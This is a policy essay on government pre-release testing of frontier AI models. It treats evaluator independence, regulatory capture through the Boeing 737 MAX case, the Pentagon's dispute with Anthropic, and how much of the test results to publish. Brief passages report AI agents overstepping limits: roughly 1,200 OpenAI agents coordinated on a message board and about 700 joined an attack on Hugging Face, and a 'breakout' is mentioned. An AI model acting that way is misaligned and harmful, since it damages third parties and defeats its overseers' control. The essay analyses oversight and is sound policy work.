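However, spies can only use a flaw while it remains unrepaired. If the NSA found a serious weakness in a common operating system during its 30 days, it would have to choose between telling the manufacturer and keeping the weakness secret for its own use. Keeping it secret can lead to serious harm. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, exploited a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly known about for years.

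There is no public evidence that the NSA has used early access this way. The order lets developers set conditions on how the government uses a model, so a company could ask the agency to report every flaw it finds to whoever can fix it. No developer is publicly known to have obtained such a promise.

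## Keeping evaluators independent of companies and politicians

An agency that tests a model may also want to use it, promote it or punish its maker, and any of these aims can distort the testing. Evaluators can lose their independence if they rely on a company for access, expertise or future jobs, or if their superiors want something other than an accurate result. A government can also damage testing by using its power over a company in an unrelated dispute, even if it never interferes in a test. The company may then treat every official as a possible opponent and tell them as little as it can.

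### How an industry bends its regulator

Regulatory capture happens when a public body's decisions come to favour the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few companies each have a lot to gain from a regulator's decision, so they pay lobbyists to influence it, while millions of citizens each have little at stake and mostly don't notice. Capture doesn't require bribery, because officials who work with a company's engineers every day, and rely on them to explain the product, can slowly come to see its problems as the engineers do.

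Capture is hard to prove because a decision that favors a company may also be correct. The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well-documented case because two crashes led investigators to read the company's internal messages.

### Boeing staff as the government's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let companies' own staff carry out some of its checks, a practice called delegation. It used to appoint these people individually, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. From 2009 it authorised Boeing as an organisation instead, and Boeing chose and managed the employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

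The FAA had a practical reason for this. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that doing the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only when the plane was both at a steep angle to the oncoming air and under a high g-force, and it could tilt the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds. The new version could repeatedly tilt the tail by 2.5 degrees and needed a reading from only one sensor.

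The FAA's engineers had a safety assessment that still gave the old figure. Some of the agency's test pilots knew MCAS had changed. But in October 2019, a panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions found that the information had reached the FAA in fragments, so nobody there could judge the whole system. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed believed it would act only in rare high-speed conditions.

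Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the software inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots couldn't stop it from forcing the nose down. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

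### What Congress found

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results of its 18-month inquiry in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software moved the tail unexpectedly, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and didn't tell the agency.

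Boeing also learned in 2017 that a warning light for disagreeing sensors didn't work on most MAX aircraft, and the FAA found out only after the first crash. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this work for the FAA reported some undue pressure.

The committee also blamed the FAA. The agency's managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, including in a dispute about protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Officials knew about this danger when the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, so better information alone would not have solved the problem.

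Others defended delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and should be improved rather than replaced. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. Such deception might have got past government inspectors too. But under delegation, many of the people best placed to correct the FAA's mistake depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

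### How delegation changed

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA now approves each employee whom a large manufacturer chooses to act for the agency, and gives them a contact on the agency's staff. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, such as changes to software like MCAS, and can be fined for pressuring these employees. The FAA must also review new and critical design features itself before delegating work on them.

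An expert panel requested by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made it harder to retaliate against these employees, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production and putting more inspectors in its factories. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks so that the agency could compare the results and its inspectors had more time to watch the assembly line. This is a sensible way to restore trust, because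 the FAA still does enough of the work to notice if Boeing's standards slip.

AI developers already check more of their own work than Boeing did. Their staff run most of the tests, and no US agency approves those staff or gives them a protected way to report a worrying result. The MCAS case also suggests that testing agreements should require a company to tell evaluators about any important change it makes after they have formed a view of the model.

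### Who works for whom in AI evaluation

Few people can test an advanced model well, and many of those who can learned how at the companies that build such models. Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at what is now CAISI, had led a team at OpenAI. UK AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year, and said he would give the money to charity.

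These moves don't show that anyone softened a finding. An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, but may also try to impress it by being a tough opponent. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined firms defending companies had, on the whole, been tougher than their colleagues. Long bans on changing jobs would deter the experts a small agency most needs. A narrower rule that stops staff from testing a company while discussing a job there would remove the worst conflicts with few drawbacks.

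Money is a smaller problem so far. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services helped back a £15 million fund for alignment research that UK AISI launched in 2025. The fund pays for outside research rather than the institute's evaluations, but it gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with companies it examines.

An evaluator's strongest dependence is probably on developers for access to their models. When that access is voluntary, an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get the next model. UK AISI's experience is encouraging, because OpenAI gave it privileged access to GPT-6.2 Astra even after the institute had published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's attacks. But outsiders see only the findings an evaluator publishes, so they would not know if it had dropped one to protect its access.

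### A small agency moves closer to the White House

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press investigation that ABC News published in November 2026. If each expert cost $300,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing. An agency that small has to rely on companies for much of its expertise. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that the company doesn't see a stronger evaluator as a threat.

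The center's leadership has been as uncertain as its funding. A new director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center.

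Critics of the new arrangement worry that officials could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press mentioned no case of this. But informal reporting makes interference harder to detect, because a telephone call leaves fewer records than a written order. It may also affect what staff decide to investigate, especially if they have just seen a director dismissed.

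Moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. Powerful people may never read an alarming result from an obscure technical office. If CAISI found that a model could help attack the electricity grid, direct access to the White House might help it warn utilities days earlier.

Other agencies' experience suggests that influence based on closeness to the president is unreliable. The Office of the National Cyber Director is inside the White House, yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more say than the director over the first draft of the AI security order, according to Frazier's *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026). Neither man got advance notice when Trump called off the signing. Frazier draws on an earlier argument that the director's influence depends on being close to the president and having his confidence, because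 the office has few powers of its own.

A president who dislikes an agency can badly weaken it. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, lost roughly a third of its staff after the start of 2025. A person familiar with Trump's thinking said he disliked CISA because of a former director's statement about the security of the 2020 election. His dislike may not explain all of the losses, since the administration cut staff at many agencies and some experts had already doubted CISA's effectiveness. In May 2026, CISA's acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people. Still, evaluators could reasonably fear the same treatment if they had to report that a favoured company's model was dangerous.

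CAISI would therefore gain most from a formal duty to brief the White House on urgent dangers and a rule that only its own technical staff can change a finding. Together, these could let it bring dangers to the president's attention without having to stay in his favor.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms, not a safety test. The contract barred two military uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. The company gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and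 that existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to ban the company as a danger even though he considered its product important enough to take by compulsion.

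Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to stop all business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal in early March under two laws.

Within days, the dispute about weapons and surveillance interrupted the NNSA's nuclear partnership with Anthropic. The agency told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. Taken literally, these instructions covered testing Claude for nuclear risks. Judge Rita Lin of the district court later suspended the government's measures, on 26 March.

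### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation made under the older law, along with Trump's ban and the contractor boycott. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

Much of her evidence came from the government's own documents. The government's justification was a four-page memorandum that an undersecretary, Emil Michael, wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. In it, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after the designation became formal, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the company showed that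 it couldn't reach a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority cited Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions, and had given the company a fair chance to object.

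The two laws differ, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin's account fits the emails and the timing better. The appeals judges were more convincing in saying that a military can reject a supplier that won't accept its terms, which Lin did not dispute. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why contractors should have to stop using Anthropic in their civilian work.

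In November 2026 the designation under the 2018 act was still in force. Stanciuc reports that it bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government was expected to appeal against that ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as continuing a month later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

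### What other companies may conclude

Anthropic had cooperated with the government more closely than most developers. It had held a Top Secret facility clearance since passing an 18-month review, and the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about it before their dispute became public. The Pentagon blacklisted it anyway. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

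Government agencies may also object to a company's safeguards. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but government lawyers later brought it up repeatedly in court. A company that tightens its filters because CAISI found a weakness may annoy another agency if its staff start getting refusals. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which officials get a less restricted version.

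Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

So far the dispute hasn't visibly scared companies away from testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May, two months after the designation. Anthropic itself briefed officials on Claude Mythos before announcing it in April, and later gave government partners access. The companies may believe testing is useful or that CAISI is different from the Pentagon. They may also have concluded that it is dangerous to say no to this administration.

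If companies sign agreements out of fear, the government may get more agreements but less candid information. A frightened company can hand over a model on time while its lawyers remove anything awkward from the accompanying documents. Philadelphia Electric tried something similar with INPO during the Peach Bottom affair. The public also has less reason to trust the results. If CAISI reported a serious flaw in Claude during the dispute, some readers would suspect a political motive, even if the finding was correct.

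### Money that nobody can withhold

The simplest remedy is to give evaluators enough money and make it hard to take away. Congress could fund CAISI for several years at a time and give its director a fixed term. The money could come from developers, as long as they had no say over it. The NRC collects most of its budget through compulsory fees on the companies it regulates, so a plant owner can't cut the agency's income by complaining about an inspection.

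A larger budget would also make CAISI less dependent on companies' expertise. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) compared nine inspection and auditing systems, mostly in high-risk industries. They concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI.

However, legal protection does not always stop a president from dismissing a director. The NRC is an independent agency whose commissioners serve five-year terms, but Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

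### Separating the people who set and apply the standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both help set the hacking threshold and apply it, because nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. If one body set the threshold and another applied it, an official who wanted a particular result would have to persuade both.

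There is also a good case for separating testing from promotion. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the NRC. CAISI's job of defending American developers against foreign rules creates a similar conflict. Moving that job to another part of the Commerce Department would be cheap, but it wouldn't be enough. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's duties in 1996, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes still happened more than twenty years later.

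### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to use federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These nonprofit institutions work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The federation's suggestions include the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE. They already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity.

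The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that an extra step would take time and money, but thinks both are manageable because the centres already work for the Pentagon.

That is also the proposal's main weakness. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would sponsor the assessors, and it has been fighting Anthropic in court. A centre that cleared an Anthropic model might be contradicting its most important customer. A different sponsor, such as NIST, would help. NIST already sponsors a cybersecurity research centre run by MITRE and could commission assessments through it. The president would still have authority over NIST, but the assessors would no longer answer to the department in the dispute.

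### Private auditors

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that require access to a model's inner workings, because the dangers are serious, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to check. Under public supervision, private firms could audit a company's management and security and run tests that need only ordinary queries. This division of work makes sense for nuclear and biological dangers, where private firms might not be able to get the secret information they need for testing.

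Private auditors are harder for a president to control, but they have the same problem as Boeing's inspectors if the company pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a solution in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

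Under the White House accord, each AI company chooses its own outside auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A public body could assign auditors instead and repeat a sample of their tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few qualified AI auditors and no agreed limit to measure a model against. But repeating tests would at least expose an auditor who left out bad results.

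### Limits on what officials can do with test results

None of these remedies stops a president from punishing a company over an unrelated dispute. To protect against that, companies need limits on how the government uses what they disclose. A law could bar agencies from using test results or confidential documents in procurement disputes unless the material contains evidence of a crime or an immediate danger. It could also require the government to give a domestic developer written reasons and a chance to reply before blacklisting it.

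| Remedy | Dependence on companies | Political pressure on evaluators | Punishment over unrelated disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure funding and fixed terms | Helps | Helps somewhat | No effect |
| Separate bodies to set and apply standards | Little effect | Helps | Little effect |
| Federally funded research centres | Helps | Depends on the sponsor | No effect, and could make it worse if the Pentagon is the sponsor |
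| Private auditors assigned by a public body | Helps | Helps somewhat | Helps if the company's documents stay with the auditor |
| Legal limits on using test information | No effect | Little effect | Helps |

Such a law would give a company already in a dispute one less reason to hide a problem from CAISI. It would not have prevented the quarrel with Anthropic, because the Pentagon didn't need test results to start it. It would also let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, which both courts agreed it could do.

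## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

Legal limits on how agencies use test results would protect companies from officials. People outside the arrangement need a way to tell whether the tests find anything and whether anyone acts on the findings. Most of them will never see an unreleased model or a classified benchmark, and many shouldn't. But a testing partnership produces several kinds of information, and secrecy is much easier to justify for some than for others.

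### Who gets hurt

| Information | Who publication can harm | Who secrecy can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | The public, if developers train models to pass the published questions or criminals copy an attack | Researchers, who can't check whether a test measures anything useful |
| Threshold for concern | The public, if a developer aims just below it | Developers, who can't plan, and their rivals, who can't tell whether officials treat everyone alike |
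| Results | The developer, and possible victims if a result points to a promising attack | Customers deciding how far to trust a model, and defenders who need a warning |
| Flaws found | Users, until the developer fixes the flaw | Other developers with the same flaw, and users if the developer never fixes it |
| Terms of the agreement | The company's bargaining position, slightly | Anyone trying to judge what a clean result means |
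| Decision taken | The developer's sales | Companies that officials refuse, and voters |

There is little reason to keep a flaw secret once the developer has fixed it. Whether to publish a testing method depends more on the level of detail than on timing. An evaluator can say that it tests whether a model can take over a simulated company network while keeping the network's design secret. The terms of the agreement are the easiest to publish, because a criminal gains almost nothing from learning that CAISI gets a model three weeks before release. US officials did nearly the opposite in 2026, withholding even terms and decisions.

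### What CAISI stopped publishing

In June 2026 Trump administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the original Wall Street Journal story, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

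The Journal linked the instruction to a growing worry that models such as Claude Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not publicly give this reason, and its spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The worry is a good reason to withhold the steps of an attack, but a weaker one to withhold findings about how capable a model is, since UK AISI had already published its results on Mythos Preview in April.

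CAISI still published some assessments during the pause. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report published on 8 July, CAISI judged this Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. Either officials made exceptions or the pause was mainly about American companies' models. In the second case, CAISI's published record would be misleading, because readers would see a list of faults in Chinese models and nothing comparable about their American competitors. By November, ABC News reported, CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

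Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that they had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In August Ro Khanna, a House Democrat, asked the commerce secretary to justify the block on reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had told it to publish such work as appropriate.

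Khanna also asked about the testing agreements. By 11 May the Commerce Department's page about its agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft had disappeared, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link later led to CAISI's general website.

On 19 August the Commerce Department issued a revised scientific integrity policy that drops commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). This may make it easier for officials to hold back findings. The committee's published letter to the commerce secretary is about economic and population statistics and doesn't mention CAISI, but the policy applies to the department's agencies, so it presumably covers CAISI too.

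### The framework that officials won't release

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework for testing new models was finished, but would not describe it. The official accepted that the framework was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the framework was meant to check, had reviewed a draft (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), so they knew more about it than most of Congress did.

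On the same day, five Democratic senators sent the administration nine sets of questions in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They asked what standards and legal powers officials were using, whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and how a company could challenge a restriction. They also asked how officials keep records of the model changes they request informally, since a request made by phone may leave nothing for a court or a journalist to find. The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

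The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sent Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, and expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It says secrecy harms software firms outside the scheme, which can't find out how to become trusted partners; customers, who can't tell whether their suppliers have early access; and independent evaluators, who can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of breakout that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

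The nonprofit's own account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), supports rigorous tests of frontier models but argues that the administration has punished AI companies before and hasn't earned blind trust.

In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused to release anything, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and the accompanying index, in which officials had to describe each record and justify withholding it. The 30 records come to 60 pages:

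- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of presidential communications and internal deliberations.
- A seven-page draft executive order is dated 24 May. Officials cited the last of these grounds, along with lawyers' confidentiality. They identified this draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework.
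- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before release. Officials cited national security, the 2015 law and confidential business information, because they had derived the partners from customer lists that companies supplied.

The national security argument is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because that exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official directs this for each document. They may have done so here, or the official may have been wrong in August. The 2015 law also seems a poor fit, because it protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, and the framework is a document about procedure. A judge can read the records in private and decide,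 but Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the documents it reviewed.

The refusal still revealed the dates of the emails, which run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The index is also better evidence than the anonymous sources and the staff memo that the government had a say over individual recipients. It suggests that companies proposed names from their customer lists and officials then approved some or all of them.

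Members of Congress have had little more success than the nonprofit. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her press release doesn't mention CAISI, and she belongs to the minority party, which can't issue a subpoena by itself.

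### What the law protects

The customer lists fall under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which can be a company. Courts have argued for decades over what "confidential" means, and one of the main cases came from the nuclear industry.

In 1974 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that commercial information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. An agency that wanted to keep commercial information secret therefore had to show that releasing it would do some damage.

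INPO was voluntarily giving the NRC its reports on safety incidents, on condition that the NRC didn't release them without permission. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked for the reports. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full appeals court sided with the agency and created a separate rule for information that companies volunteer. It is confidential if the supplier doesn't customarily release it to the public. The court kept the older, stricter test for information that the government compels companies to provide.

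The campaigners had warned that the new rule would invite collusion, because an agency with the power to demand a document could instead ask for it to be handed over voluntarily, so that both sides could keep it secret. The majority answered that the act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Four judges, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented.

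The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop received through the federal food stamp program. The court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court left open whether the assurance is essential.

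An AI company that sends CAISI its internal safety tests under a confidentiality agreement easily meets this standard. The company doesn't have to show that release would help a competitor. A 2016 amendment does require agencies to foresee some harm from release before they withhold a record, but judges have disagreed about how much this adds for business information. Officials also can't release trade secrets at their own discretion, because a separate criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose them without authority.

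The exemption covers only information obtained from outside the government, so it arguably doesn't cover a score that CAISI's staff produced on their own test, or terms that officials wrote into an agreement. The government would then need another ground for withholding them, such as classification or the protection of drafts. A result that reveals how a company's filter works would probably still be exempt, because the company supplied the underlying secret.

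*Argus Leader* also means that a compulsory testing law wouldn't by itself make companies' files public. Companies no longer have to show that disclosure would harm them competitively, so they can keep secret much of what the government forces them to hand over. If lawmakers want the public to see something, they have to write that into the statute.

### What Britain and the developers publish

UK AISI names the models it tests and often gives success rates, the number of attempts and the main limits of the test. For its comparison of open and closed models, it described two kinds of test: short tasks at four levels of difficulty and long attacks on simulated networks. A reader can tell roughly what a score means without being given attacks to copy. The institute also published an account of its own accident in July.

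UK AISI chooses what to publish, and no law requires it to publish a result that would annoy a developer it depends on. Its reports are strongest on hacking, where a percentage reveals little that would help an attacker. A result in biology could be more useful to an attacker, particularly if it showed which step the model helped with most.

Developers' own reports are the other main source, and sometimes the only one. Their weakness is that a developer decides which government findings to include and how to describe them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their 2025 posts.

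Companies can be forthcoming when they have a reason to be. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, independent groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 records of what the agents did and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy cites this level of disclosure as the standard the government should meet. The comparison is a little generous to OpenAI, which could hardly have stayed silent because Hugging Face already knew about the attack.

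### Candour and pressure

The best argument for confidentiality is that companies will tell evaluators more. INPO keeps its grades secret partly for this reason, and the *Critical Mass* judges accepted that the NRC might stop receiving the reports if it released them. The drawback is that an overseer may learn about a problem and fail to get it fixed, and nobody outside would be able to complain.

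Suppose a company knows of ten problems in a model. Under full secrecy, it tells the evaluator about nine and fixes half of those, or 4.5 on average. If the evaluator publishes everything, the company discloses only six but fixes 90% of them, or 5.4 on average. In this made-up example, publication cuts disclosures by a third, so it gets more problems fixed only because it raises the repair rate from 50% to above 75%. Nobody has measured either effect for AI companies.

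An evaluator can publish its overall finding and what the company did about it while keeping the details secret. This gives the public enough information to press the company to fix the model. The company's engineers can still be candid with the evaluator, because they worry mainly about exposing details such as how a filter works or what a careless colleague wrote. Britain's Huawei oversight board took this approach in its annual reports, which severely criticised the company's engineering without giving attackers a list of usable faults.

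### Saying that something is missing

METR received internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

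Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed this, so readers know the conclusion, who removed the evidence and why, and that the missing evidence mattered a great deal. This is much more useful than an unexplained redaction, which could hide anything from a decisive experiment to an employee's contact details.

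The reader still can't check the estimate. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could copy a research method, but it is also convenient for a company that doesn't want its rivals to have the information anyway. The assessment is more credible because METR was willing to contradict Anthropic, saying in a separate review that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

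The White House's index of withheld records gives similar information, such as dates, lengths and reasons. But the government produced it only after a lawsuit, and it includes no outside judgement of how important the withheld pages are.

### A short notice for every test

Government evaluators could publish a notice of about a page for every test of an unreleased model, soon after the model is released. Here is what a notice might contain, with an invented example.

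| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Model X, tested 2–27 March, released 10 April |
| Access | Version without safeguards and its full reasoning; no internal documents |
| Method in general terms | Simulated company networks, 20 attempts each |
| Overall finding | Serious concern about hacking |
| Action taken | Developer added a filter on 3 April; evaluator retested it and found one remaining weakness |
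| Withheld | Details of two attacks, at the evaluator's request; one design document, at the company's request; the evaluator considers the attacks important and the document minor |

The company could see the notice before it is published and ask the evaluator to remove a trade secret, but it shouldn't be able to change the finding. The notice should give the dates of the test and describe the access the evaluator had, because a finding of "no serious concern" means little if the evaluator had only two days with a finished chatbot.

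The details would go to legislators with security clearances and to an inspector general, like the one who examined the SEC's supervision of Bear Stearns. The senators requested a similar split, with a public answer and a classified annex. Legislators can change the law or the budget, and an inspector general can compare the notice with the full file and report whether the notice was fair.

Congress and inspectors general can both fail as overseers. Lofgren's experience suggests that a minority legislator who has to ask for documents may wait years, so a statute should require the evaluator to send them automatically to legislators from both parties. Inspectors general are vulnerable to the president, who dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Sending the file to both Congress and an inspector general at least prevents any single official from suppressing it.

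The scheme would have done little harm in the cases that are public. CAISI could have announced the flaws in ChatGPT Agent as soon as OpenAI had repaired them. The NNSA's tests of Claude are a harder case, because even the overall finding was sensitive. But the models from those first tests are long out of date, so a notice published now could give the finding without much helping anyone who might misuse it. The public would then learn whether the filter was a response to a danger that somebody had seen.

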